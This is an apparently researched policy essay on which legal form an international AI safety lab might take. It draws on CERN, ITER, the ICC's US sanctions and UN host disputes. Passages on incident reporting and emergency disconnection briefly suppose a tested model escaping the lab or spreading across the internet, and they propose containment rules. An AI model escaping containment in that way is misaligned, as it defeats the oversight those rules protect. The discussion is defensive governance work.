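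Nearly four years later, ITER still did not have permission to assemble the vessel. Three of its nine sections were in the pit at the end of 2025, and ITER planned to apply for authorisation in 2026, according to ASNR. The regulator was only partly responsible for the wait, because ITER had also been repairing a corroded cooling system and sections with the wrong dimensions, and had revised its whole plan in 2024. The repairs also suggest that the regulator had been right to ask about mismatched edges. ASNR inspected the site five times in 2025 and criticised ITER's record-keeping, its handling of defects and its attention to the effects of design changes.

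French law did not always suit ITER's reactor. Regulations treated its vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category that came from power reactors, where pressure is the main load, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). The main forces on ITER's vessel are electromagnetic. According to ASNR's decision (2026), ITER asked for an exemption on 5 March 2025, and the regulator consulted the public for two weeks in the spring of 2026. It granted the request on 14 April. A reactor that takes decades to build can absorb a delay of more than thirteen months, but an AI safety lab might have only a few weeks to test a new model before its release.

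### The IAEA and Austria agree on safeguards

Section 5 of the IAEA's agreement with Austria requires appropriate safeguards for the agency's research facilities. If a facility may be hazardous, the IAEA must agree the safeguards with the Austrian authorities, so neither side can set them alone. The agency could hardly, in good faith, use its rule-making power to avoid safeguards it had accepted.

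Section 5 is much shorter than CERN's agreement and leaves reports and visits to later negotiation, which makes it easier to sign but more open to dispute. An AI lab that copied it would first have to define "hazardous", because the lab's computers would pose little danger to the people next door, but a program that escaped from them could do damage on another continent.

### Contractors and neighbours

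Guards, cleaners and maintenance crews at CERN often work for outside firms, and the host agreements do not cover their jobs. The labour law that applied to them used to change at the French-Swiss border, so a cleaner who worked on both sides could be covered by two different minimum wages in one day. Some firms did not apply the rules consistently, and their staff held strikes and demonstrations for years.

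CERN asked its host states for a solution in January 2003, and the parties signed two agreements on 18 October 2010. The agreements apply to each contract the law of the country where most of the work is likely to take place. CERN determines this before inviting bids, using measurable facts such as the number of lifts to maintain or the floor area to clean. The chosen law governs matters including pay, hours, holidays, and health and safety, but not tax or social insurance.

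The hosts rejected applying the law of each firm's home country, because a firm could have chosen the cheaper law by opening an office across the border. The unions wanted one special set of rules for the whole site but accepted that the two countries' laws were too different. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Genehmigung der mit Frankreich und dem CERN abgeschlossenen Abkommen* (2012), its request for parliamentary approval of the agreements, explained that labour inspectors from either country could investigate anywhere on the site, following their own national procedures even on the other country's soil.

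An AI lab could safely allow labour inspections, because an inspector needs to see payrolls, rotas and perhaps the cooling plant, but has no reason to open a file of test results. The lab's headquarters agreement could admit inspectors for a named purpose and limit what they may examine.

Neighbours can instead challenge the host state's own decisions. Opponents of CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel could not sue CERN, so they took the French state to court. AGENA, a local environmental group, sued alongside a trade union, a farmers' union and two landowners to stop an exploratory tunnel at the foot of the Jura mountains. A court in Lyon halted the work on 25 June 1981. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling on 15 December, according to Drouet, Gassmann and Belina (2021), in *Contestations autour de la construction de collisionneurs de particules du CERN*,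 a student paper based partly on an activist's archive.

The main tunnel then went through an impact study and a public inquiry, and France declared it of public utility in May 1983. The French part would run beneath several hundred plots of land. CERN held 173 information meetings in France, according to its *Retour d'expérience sur le LEP et le LHC* (2026). CERN told worried residents that the radiation would be negligible and that the organization had to respect French and Swiss limits.

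The case that followed, *Girod de l'Ain and Others*, dated 25 July 1986, was named after Bertrand Girod de l'Ain, a journalist and professor who represented AGENA. The questions before the court included whether the environmental studies were adequate, whether France could take land in order to lease it to CERN, and whether CERN's expansion required France to amend its agreements with the organisation. The French courts rejected the challenges to the 1983 decree, according to Drouet and colleagues, and the collider started up in 1989.

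The opponents lost, but they had stopped the digging for almost six months without CERN waiving its immunity. An AI lab that needed a new data hall or power line could face the same kind of lawsuit over the host's planning decisions.

### Would the EU AI Act cover the lab?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no general exemption for international organisations, but Article 2 exempts them when they use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the Union or its member states, provided that they protect fundamental rights. This exemption would be pointless if the Act never applied to such organisations, so the legislators seem to have assumed that it could apply to them.

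Research has broader exclusions. The Act does not apply to models and systems that someone develops and uses solely for scientific research. Nor does it apply to research and testing before a product goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. For a lab in the Union, the position would be roughly this:

| What the lab does | Position under the AI Act |
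|---|---|
| Builds a model solely for scientific research | Excluded |
| Tests a company's unreleased model on an isolated network | Excluded |
| Tests an unreleased system in a working hospital | The exclusion for testing does not apply |
| Tests a model that is already on sale | The exclusion for testing does not apply, but the lab would probably have few duties |
| Releases a testing tool to the public | The lab may have a provider's duties if the release counts as commercial activity |
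| Uses AI to rank job applicants | Covered, as a high-risk use |

The Act would thus cover a treaty-based lab, but not most of its work, because that work is research. A university doing the same work would be in much the same position. The treaty would matter more for enforcement. If national officials wanted to inspect the lab's recruitment software, the inviolability of its premises would bar them from entering unless the headquarters agreement allowed it.

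An EU country could not promise the lab that the Act would not apply, because a member state cannot waive EU law. France met a similar limit when it negotiated the labour agreements for CERN. The EU concluded that the subject fell within its own powers, so France had to seek the European Commission's consent. It did so in May 2007 but did not receive consent until March 2010, after the EU had adopted a new regulation on such agreements. France also had to submit CERN's radiation agreement to the Commission under the Euratom treaty on nuclear energy.

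The Union could avoid some of these problems by joining the lab's founding treaty, as Euratom did with ITER's. The Union's international agreements take precedence over its ordinary legislation, so the treaty could specify which parts of the AI Act apply to the lab and who enforces them.

### Exemption or agreed inspection

The case for exempting an AI safety lab from national safety regulation is that no single host should control its research. ITER's members could accept a French licence because the regulator's questions, such as whether a concrete slab could bear its load, were largely separate from the scientists' questions about plasma. At an AI safety lab, the regulator and the researchers might both be asking whether a model is dangerous. If an official had to approve each test, the host could delay an evaluation of its leading company's model until after the release and give a plausible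 safety reason.

Full exemption from national safety rules would leave everyone else relying on the lab's assurances. Companies would be lending it their most valuable software, and member governments might share secrets. Outsiders harmed by a leak would be unlikely to get compensation, which makes prevention more important. China, Russia and the United States all agreed that ITER would follow French nuclear law, which weakens the argument that rival powers would never accept one host's inspectors. They might be less willing to accept inspectors who could copy an unreleased model than inspectors who examine welds.

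Agreed inspection, as at CERN, is the better starting point. CERN has the advantage of two host states, whose officials often inspect together and can watch each other. A lab with a single host could get a similar check by pairing each host inspector with one from another member state. The lab should also allow some visits at a day's notice. CERN normally knows the dates and topics of inspections in advance, which is adequate for checking whether a safety system works but makes it hard to discover whether staff have been switching it off.

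### Model testing, incidents and physical security

CERN's certification procedure fits model testing best. The lab would write rules on how to isolate its networks, who may run a dangerous model and when to stop a test. The host and another member would certify the rules and check whether staff follow them, but they would not approve individual tests or see the results.

Certification is harder for AI than for radiation because there is far less to compare a lab's rules with. CERN's regulators could compare its rules with detailed national law and decades of international standards. The AI lab's agreement could put its technical standards in an annex and let the parties update them at regular meetings. CERN's agreement already lets its parties update its annexes this way, without a new round of ratification.

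CERN's duty to report significant events immediately would also suit an AI lab, but AI has no severity scale as well established as the nuclear one. The agreement would therefore have to list the reportable events, such as an outsider gaining access to model weights or a program under test reaching a computer outside the lab. The lab should notify the host and the other members at the same time, so that the host does not learn of an event before the others. Its first report could explain what happened and how to limit the damage, without details that would help someone repeat an attack.

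The ITER model suits physical security better. The host's ordinary law could govern fire safety, wiring, construction and protection against break-ins, and inspectors could examine the server room but not the data. The agreement could also borrow the hold point, so that the lab would not receive its first sensitive model until the host and another member had approved the building, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The host and the other member should have a fixed time to decide, perhaps 30 days, after which the lab could ask an arbitrator to rule.

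The host would still need a way to stop an urgent danger, such as a test program spreading through the public internet. CERN's hosts can request a suspension, but an AI incident might move too fast to wait for a reply. A new agreement could let the host order the lab to disconnect its computers for up to 72 hours, and require the consent of the lab's council or an arbitrator for any extension. The order should cover only the systems involved in the incident, so that the host could not use it to interrupt an unrelated evaluation.

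## What a host agreement cannot prevent

A headquarters agreement binds only the organisation and its host state, so other countries can disrupt the organisation's work without breaking the agreement. The host may also break it if the political gain seems to outweigh the consequences. CERN met interference in its own member states and largely solved the problem. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague faces much heavier pressure from the United States, which never joined it. The United Nations' host has refused entry to some of the organisation's visitors.

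### CERN's trouble in other member states

Until the 2004 protocol, only Switzerland and France had formally recognised CERN's capacity to make contracts, own property and go to court. CERN's pension fund, which is legally part of CERN, therefore had difficulty investing in some markets, Gröniger-Voss told the CERN Bulletin. CERN also faced taxes and border delays during construction of the Large Hadron Collider.

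The protocol's preamble, reproduced on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl, promises CERN "equal treatment on the territory of all the States Parties to the Convention". CERN's Council set up a working group in 2001 and approved the text in December 2003. Most governments then needed their parliaments' consent, so the protocol took effect only in 2007. An AI safety lab that waited for its first border dispute before drafting a protocol might go six years without protection.

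By June 2026, 22 states had joined CERN's protocol. They include every CERN member except the two hosts and the two newest members, Estonia and Slovenia. Latvia, an associate member, has also joined. The protocol is open to other countries that cooperate with CERN, according to the CERN Courier. In 2007, Gröniger-Voss said efforts were under way to bring in the United States, Russia and India, which were helping to build the Large Hadron Collider, but none of the three has joined. The remedy has worked among countries that share CERN's budget, and so lose money when one of them taxes CERN, but not with the large outside partners.

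### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, has 125 member states and a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, but this has not stopped the United States from sanctioning its officials. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who work for the court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. By late September 2026, the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and four other officials (Duval, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, 2026). The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, had sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, on 18 August (*International Criminal Court-related Designations*, 2026). People had until 17 September to wind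 down business with her, and any payment to her had to go into a blocked account (OFAC, *General License No. 12*, 2026).

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under US sanctions since August 2025, described their effects to journalists in Brussels. He cannot enter the United States, and any assets he has there are frozen. A third rule, which he called the heart of the sanctions, bars American people and companies, including Visa and Mastercard, from providing services to him. International card systems handled two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns*. Some European financial institutions also refused transactions out of caution, which lawyers call over-compliance.

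News reports in May 2025 said that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account and that British banks had blocked his money. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

None of this required the Netherlands to break its agreement with the court. Dutch police did not enter the building, and no Dutch judge heard a case against Akane or Guillou. The pressure came through private companies, which can drop a customer regardless of its immunity. A protocol like CERN's would not have helped either, because it binds only the states that join it.

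On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate". The Treasury issued four licences, which are temporary or partial exemptions, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One allows the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days. The others cover information technology, the pension plan and matters concerning detainees. The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's members time to address American concerns. Rubio also said he expected allies to join the action against the court, according to Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

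The licences offer limited protection because the US government can withdraw them at any time, as the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton argues in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). He expects companies to leave before they have to, and cites a court official's estimate that over 90 per cent of the ICC's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies in early 2025.

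The pressure reaches European firms such as ABN Amro, the court's Dutch bank. Its clearing division, which settles share trades, has a large American business and made a net profit of €298 million in 2025. According to *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the United States could fine the bank, prosecute it or put it on the sanctions list if it keeps serving the court after 7 April 2027, when the sanctions take full effect. The rules are unclear, so nobody knows how likely that is, but the uncertainty alone may make a bank leave. The Dutch state is ABN Amro's largest shareholder, but even a host with a stake in the bank cannot easily guarantee an account.

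### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government condemned the sanctions and called for talks with Washington. It had told parliament it would push for the European Union's blocking statute if new sanctions seriously threatened the court's work. The EU's statement of 10 October defended the court's service providers as well as its staff, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026).

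The blocking statute is a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions and lets them claim damages. The European Commission can add the American measures to the list without a vote in favour from the member states or the European Parliament. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asked the Commission to do so immediately, warning that European banks, insurers and technology companies could face American penalties for dealing with the court. In *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), Reboul also calls on the Commission to act before the 180-day licence expires.

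Supporters and sceptics of the statute disagree about whether companies would comply with it. Duval concedes that it has had significant limitations in the past, but argues that a firm supplying the court in The Hague with catering or electricity has much less to lose in America than a bank trading with Iran. Sexton thinks most companies would rather pay a European fine than risk their access to the American financial system. Each is probably right about some suppliers. The statute might keep caterers supplying the court, but banks and large technology companies have far more American business to protect, and an AI lab would find them the hardest suppliers to replace.

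In June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bank cannot automatically refuse someone a basic payment account required by EU law solely because they are on a foreign sanctions list, according to a statement by the CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations. A basic account would let a sanctioned judge receive a salary and pay rent, but it would not make an American card network process her payments. This type of account is also for consumers, so it would not replace her court's bank.

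By early December, the Commission had still not activated the statute. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, had called it a last resort (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026), while the European Parliament wanted it updated and activated (The Brussels Times, *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure*, 2026). On 4 December, Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, said the EU was ready to take any measure needed, but gave no clear answer about the statute. He pointed instead to continuing diplomacy and a recent notice about EU companies that serve the court (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*).

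There is a reasonable case for waiting, since the statute would force companies to choose between two sets of penalties and might spoil the talks. But if Sexton is right that suppliers are already leaving, the delay harms the court.

### When the host breaks its promise

The United Nations' 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States gives each side a right to arbitration. After Congress passed a law against offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the attorney general ordered the PLO's observer mission to the UN to close. The UN asked for arbitration in 1988, but the United States declined, saying it would serve no useful purpose.

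The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. On 26 April 1988, the judges unanimously said that it did. They did not decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement, because that question was for the arbitrators. Their opinion was advisory, and no arbitration took place.

The US government sued in New York to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the United Nations, but in June 1988 Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the UN headquarters agreement. The government did not appeal, so the mission stayed open. The result depended on loose drafting in Congress, since American courts would normally apply a later statute that plainly contradicted a treaty.

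The UN has had more difficulty protecting access to visas. Its headquarters agreement bars American authorities from obstructing the travel of people with business at the UN, whatever their governments' relations with the United States. The United States claims that it can still refuse visas on security grounds, which the UN disputes. When the United States refused a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, in late 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2025, the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials, and the Assembly voted by 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

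Neither response made the United States keep its promise, and it denied the Palestinian delegation visas again in September 2026. The State Department's reasons included Palestinian legal action against Israel in international courts and payments to prisoners' families, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (Lee, 2026). These are complaints about policy and have little to do with any danger the visitors would pose in New York. A source told Al-Monitor that Abbas was among those refused (*US again denies Palestinian leader Abbas visa to attend UN assembly*, 2026). Diplomats already accredited to the UN could still represent the Palestinians (Lee, 2026).

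An AI lab would lose more from a refused visa than the General Assembly did, because a speaker can use a video link, but an evaluator who had to enter a secure room to examine an unreleased model could not.

### Safeguards for an AI safety lab

An AI safety lab would give most governments less cause for anger than a court that issues arrest warrants for prime ministers. But it would probably depend even more on American companies, because they design most advanced AI chips and run the largest cloud services. A report that delayed the release of a leading American model might also turn officials in Washington against the lab.

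The lab's members should sign a protocol on privileges and immunities together with the founding treaty, and neither should take effect without the other. CERN's protocol mostly deals with taxes, borders and lawsuits. The lab's protocol should also bar members from imposing sanctions on the lab or its staff, and from ordering companies to stop serving them. The protocol should be open to non-members that supply chips or computing power, although CERN's experience suggests that few of them would join.

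Using more than one supplier would help protect a lab against countries that stay outside. Suppose a lab uses 10,000 chips, of which it owns 2,000 and rents 8,000 from an American cloud company, and an evaluation takes six days on all of them. If the company closes the account, the same evaluation takes 30 days on the remaining chips. If the lab had rented 4,000 of the 8,000 from another supplier, it would take ten days. The second supplier must not be exposed to the same country's laws. A European cloud company with a large American business would be in ABN Amro's position, and both suppliers might close the lab's accounts in the same week.

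Owning chips is safer than renting them, because another state's export controls can stop new deliveries but cannot easily switch off machines already in the lab's building. Owned chips still need spare parts and software updates, and they become outdated quickly as models grow. A stockpile might give the lab a year or two to find another source.

Payments need similar planning. A lab with an annual budget of €100 million could keep €50 million in reserve, enough for roughly the 180 days that the ICC received. American sanctions would make money in New York unusable, and money held only in the host state would be at risk if the host broke its promise. The lab could split the reserve between the central banks of two other members, since losing American customers would hurt a central bank less than a commercial one. It would also need a way to pay staff who had lost their bank cards and accounts.

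The host can protect local suppliers. Sexton suggests that the Netherlands guarantee Dutch-based companies protection from American sanctions if they keep serving the ICC. A headquarters agreement could include such a guarantee from the start, with the host paying a supplier's losses up to a fixed sum. That might persuade an electricity company or a small software firm to keep serving the lab, but no government is likely to cover the losses of a bank shut out of the dollar system.

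Binding arbitration can be used against the host and other members, but not against a state that never agreed to it. The 1988 dispute over the PLO's UN mission stalled before any arbitrator heard it, which is another reason to let an outside authority fill a vacancy on the tribunal. The agreement should also let the tribunal order temporary measures within days and set a penalty for ignoring an award. One option is to let the lab's council move the headquarters by majority vote, at the host's expense. The threat to move is credible only if the lab already has a working second site, as the UN had in Geneva. The host should also write the agreement into national law, because Judge Palmieri's ruling in a US court kept the PLO mission open when the international remedy had failed.

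These measures would protect the lab's money and computers, but they would not guarantee its access to unreleased models. If the United States forbade its companies to lend them, the lab would have no other supplier. American membership would make such an order a breach of treaty, which is a strong reason to want the United States in the lab. But membership would also give the government with the most companies to protect a vote on the lab's budget and its Director-General.

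## Which legal forms qualify for privileges

Most of the safeguards described so far assume that governments would create the lab by treaty. Governments could instead register a company, set up a foundation or have the European Union create a body for them. Some countries can grant privileges to a foundation, as Switzerland has done in Geneva, so a lab can get privileges from its host without a founding treaty. But other countries have no obligations to such a foundation until they accept them, and some legal forms that sound international give no protection from the host's police or courts.

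### Five forms compared

The table gives the usual position in Europe, though the terms of a particular agreement can change it.

| Form and example | Immunity from suit | Inviolable premises | Salaries free of national tax | VAT relief | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation (CERN) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly five years from proposal to treaty in force |
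| European Research Infrastructure Consortium (European Spallation Source) | No | No | No | Yes | Often one to three years |
| EU joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | No general immunity | Yes, within the EU | Yes, for staff under EU rules | Yes, on larger official purchases | 10 months to start, 32 to run its own affairs |
| National company with foreign public shareholders (European XFEL) | No | No | No | Not automatically | Weeks to register, years to agree on shares and money |
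| Foundation with privileges from its host (Global Fund) | If the host agrees | If the host agrees | If the host agrees | If the host agrees | 35 months from foundation to host agreement |

Treaties are slow largely because national parliaments have to approve them. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, the physicist Louis de Broglie officially proposed CERN in 1949, and its convention took effect only in September 1954. An AI treaty can move faster if one government promotes it strongly enough. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement within a year. Unlike CERN, however, that organisation has no laboratory to pay for, and signing the agreement does not ratify it.

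The European Commission can create a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) by decision under a 2009 EU regulation, without ratification, for a research facility that several countries run together. The host must first declare that it recognises the consortium as an international body for VAT purposes. The resulting tax relief would save a lab €40 million on €200 million of computers in a country with 20 per cent VAT, if the lab could not otherwise reclaim the tax. But an ERIC has no immunity and no inviolable premises, and its staff pay ordinary income tax. Countries outside Europe can join, though EU members and countries associated with the EU's research programmes must hold most of the votes.

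A joint undertaking is an EU body that pools money from the Union, national governments and often companies. EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers, is one. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities makes its premises and archives inviolable, and nobody can seize its property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. The protocol does not give it general immunity from lawsuits, so the payments firm in the earlier example of a leaked model could sue a joint undertaking for damages in the EU's own courts. The firm would have little hope of suing a lab with CERN's terms. This is the best of the five arrangements for outsiders, and the lab could still keep the police out of its server room.

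The protocol covers only the EU, so a joint undertaking with a test site in London or Toronto would need a separate agreement there. EU rules on public access to documents would also apply, and the lab would have to rely on the exceptions for security and commercial secrets to refuse a journalist's request for its test results.

European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company whose shareholders include research bodies from other countries. Governments signed a convention in 2009 on its funding and management, but such a treaty does not make a company an international organisation. German courts can hear claims against it, and its employees pay German income tax. If an AI lab took this form, a prosecutor with a warrant could remove a server holding another country's files.

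The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, are foundations under Swiss law. The Global Fund began in January 2002, and Switzerland signed an agreement on its legal status in December 2004. Gavi obtained a similar agreement in 2009. These agreements gave them many of the privileges a treaty organisation gets in Geneva, including immunity and inviolable premises. Outside Switzerland, the Global Fund had to request privileges from each country separately. The United States granted them by executive order in January 2006, under a 1945 act that also allows a president to revoke them.

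### What the AI proposals say

Most proposals for an international AI lab say much more about its research than its legal status. The label "CERN for AI" does not identify a legal form either. In the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the author cites a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, ranging from an institute that tests models to a joint project to build them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leaves open whether the body would be a government agency or a non-profit that governments fund. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal, describes four institutions, one of which is an American-led public-private partnership of allies.

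Chatham House, a London policy institute, comes closest to arguing for treaty status as protection from political pressure. In an article, it argues that CERN is better insulated from such pressure than even national labs because of its intergovernmental status, its privileges and immunities, and its direct funding by governments. This is convincing for pressure from a host state, which cannot tax CERN's budget or search its offices, but less convincing for pressure from outside the host state. The International Criminal Court also has treaty status, and American sanctions still affected it through its bank and software suppliers.

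The same article suggests that founding an international body may be harder now than just after the Second World War, and that a lab that does not build the most capable models would depend on companies for information about them. No legal form removes that dependence, because immunity keeps officials out of the lab's building but does not give the lab a right to anyone's model.

The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, a network of AI researchers, also favours the original model. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, the network puts treaty status first among six attributes behind CERN's success because it provides political legitimacy and financial stability. Those are good reasons to want a treaty, but they have little to do with immunity. A government can promise a company funding for ten years, as the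 European XFEL partners promised to pay for construction.

The most detailed legal argument is for a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the TFEU, one of the EU's two main treaties. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose an institution that would build trustworthy AI models, with €30–35 billion for its first three years. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, asked a non-profit called The Good Lobby to compare six existing institutional models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the ERIC form, and Imec, a Belgian non-profit research centre. The comparison favoured a joint undertaking, adapted to the new institution's needs.

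Petropoulos and colleagues started from seven legal requirements:

- freedom to hire and pay competitively
- money from the Commission, governments and companies
- commercial work as well as research
- a way to share the benefits among contributors
- public control
- full membership for like-minded countries outside the EU
- a quick start

They say a joint undertaking can meet all seven. They reject a treaty organisation because founding one would take too long. They also reject the structure of the European Research Council, which funds scientists, because it cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. They give no separate reason for rejecting an ERIC or a national non-profit like Imec, though an ERIC's mainly non-economic purpose would fit poorly with their commercial plans.

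The seven requirements do not include immunity or inviolability. That makes sense for an institution meant to strengthen European industry, since its founders would probably not expect a European host to raid it. A safety lab's findings could embarrass its host, so it would need to add both requirements. A joint undertaking would then score well on inviolability and poorly on immunity. The lab might not need the requirement for commercial work.

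Being quick to set up is a smaller advantage for a joint undertaking than it seems. The Centre for Future Generations says EuroHPC was operational in late 2018, ten months after the Commission proposed it. However, the Commission managed it until September 2020, 32 months after the proposal. An existing joint undertaking also cannot simply take on new work. The EU had to amend EuroHPC's regulation so that it could support "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and the Council of the European Union (2025) was still preparing its position on the text in December 2025. Amending a treaty like EMBL's would probably take even longer, because every member must accept the change.

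Pay is a harder problem. The think tank argues that joint undertakings can set flexible terms of employment and that EuroHPC chose its restrictive ones. It blames unclear governance for EuroHPC's administrative troubles. But according to the auditors' report it cites, EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 and attributed its recruitment problems to having few administrators and to a shortage of specialists, which a better division of powers between the board and the director would not fix.

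Flexible pay also conflicts with tax-free pay. EuroHPC's staff come under the EU's general employment rules, which set pay scales and go together with the exemption from national income tax. If a new joint undertaking hired researchers on ordinary local contracts in order to pay them more, they would probably lose the exemption, and part of the higher pay would go to covering the tax. Staff under the EU rules pay an internal tax, but it goes to the EU's budget instead of the lab's, so part of any Canadian or British contribution to salaries would end up there.

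The Centre for Future Generations has since suggested the same form for RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science. In its submission, the think tank again links independence from the Commission with competitive wages.

*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 Stanford white paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposes something much smaller, a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an American university. Other governments would help fund and govern it under a founding agreement. The white paper compares three American legal forms by how well the United States could sustain their funding, how fast they could start, and how easily foreign governments could contribute.

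Zhang and colleagues prefer a research centre under a cooperative agreement, a type of award in which the National Science Foundation pays for the work and stays closely involved. The foundation set up its first 18 national AI institutes this way in 2020 and 2021, and most were running by 2022, though each received at most $4 million a year. A federally funded research and development centre, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, offers more money over a longer period. But it takes longer to establish, and its main client is always the American government, which they admit could raise doubts about its independence. They also considered a foundation that two countries endow jointly. This is the easiest way to arrange money from abroad, but the endowment can fall behind, as with the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, whose endowment had not grown since 1984.

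Neither the university centre nor the federal one would have immunity, inviolable premises or tax-free salaries for foreign staff. The white paper's one substitute is that the research is expected to be unclassified, so foreigners without American security clearances could take part. That works for a university institute, but an AI safety lab could not test a company's unreleased model under those conditions.

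The newest European project has chosen non-profit status for its lab. In February 2026, Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) described plans for a non-profit European frontier lab whose funding, location and leadership were undecided. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) also calls the lab non-profit and puts private commitments at €800 million over five years. Non-profit status concerns what happens to a surplus, and a foundation, a company and a treaty organisation can all have it. Whether the lab could refuse entry to the police would depend on which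 of these legal forms it took.

No host government has negotiated over any of the proposals for a safety lab. A lawyer can establish that Article 187 permits a joint undertaking with unusual pay, but can't establish whether 27 governments would approve salaries several times those of their own ministers. Proposals are written to persuade, so they tend to assume the best case for the legal form they prefer and long delays for the ones they reject.

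### Treaty or lighter form?

The best argument for a treaty is that it could give the countries that fund the lab a legal claim if the host withdrew the lab's status. Suppose a foundation with Swiss-style privileges reports that a model from the host's largest AI company can disable power grids, and the host government responds by giving notice that it will end the foundation's status. The foundation can protest, but the countries that fund it are not parties to its agreement with the host and may have no legal claim of their own. If they had created the lab by treaty with the host as a member, the host could breach its obligations to all of them by ending that status. A treaty could also protect evaluators in every member country, and it would let the United States or Japan join as an equal, which neither EU form allows.

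A treaty is also better suited to inspection than to research. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will, and that governments should first agree on binding red lines and then create a body like the IAEA to verify them. Inspectors would need a treaty to gain the right to enter companies in several countries, because a foundation cannot give itself that right. The case for a treaty is weaker for a lab that tests only what companies choose to lend it.

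For that kind of lab, the case for a lighter form is strong. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has tested leading companies' unreleased models without any international privileges. Petropoulos and colleagues praise it for cutting through red tape and call it a model for "a startup within government". Companies evidently give model access to bodies they trust, even if the police can enter those bodies' premises. A foundation or company can also start hiring within months, and people it harms can sue it. Its members would bear the income tax on its salaries and perhaps VAT on its computers, but if securing tax exemptions delayed the lab's opening by five years, they would save nothing during that time.

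The British example does not show whether other governments would trust a lab on those terms, because the institute answers to one government, which already controls the building. France or India might reasonably hesitate to send confidential files to a room that British police could search.

### Starting light and converting later

Governments can change a project's legal form after it has started. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope with antennas in South Africa and Australia, began with a British company that member countries set up in 2011. Talks on a treaty opened in October 2015. Seven countries, including China, signed it in March 2019, and it took effect in January 2021. The treaty created an intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in England, to take over the company's work.

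The company had spent those years designing the telescopes, and the new organisation approved their construction in June 2021. This sequence is attractive for an AI lab, which could develop its test methods on openly available models while governments negotiated. But starting as a company does not make a treaty any quicker. The telescope treaty took more than five years, even with a working project and willing governments.

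Other conversions had different results. The European Forest Institute started in 1993 as an association under Finnish law and became an international organisation in 2005. This status later allowed it to sign the British host agreement containing the definition of premises quoted earlier. The European Spallation Source, a neutron research centre in Sweden, changed from a Swedish company into an ERIC in October 2015, during construction. It gained VAT relief but not immunity. SESAR, a joint undertaking for air traffic control, came fully under the EU's protocol on privileges only after the Council amended its founding regulation in December 2008. A more international legal form does not guarantee every privilege, so the founders need to check which ones it includes.

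If an AI lab were set up as a company, a developer that lent it a model could sue it over a leak. If the company's work then passed to a body with immunity, the developer would lose this right unless the new agreement preserved it, and might demand the model back. People with older claims against the company would also worry about losing their right to sue. The treaty could make the new organisation responsible for the company's debts and waive its immunity for anything that happened before the change.

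Conversion also depends on governments staying interested. If the lab works well enough as a foundation, busy ministers have little reason to spend years on a treaty. The host state would have the least reason to hurry, because it has the most power while the lab is a foundation. The founding agreement could set a date, such as three years after opening, by which members must either sign a treaty or vote again on whether to keep paying.

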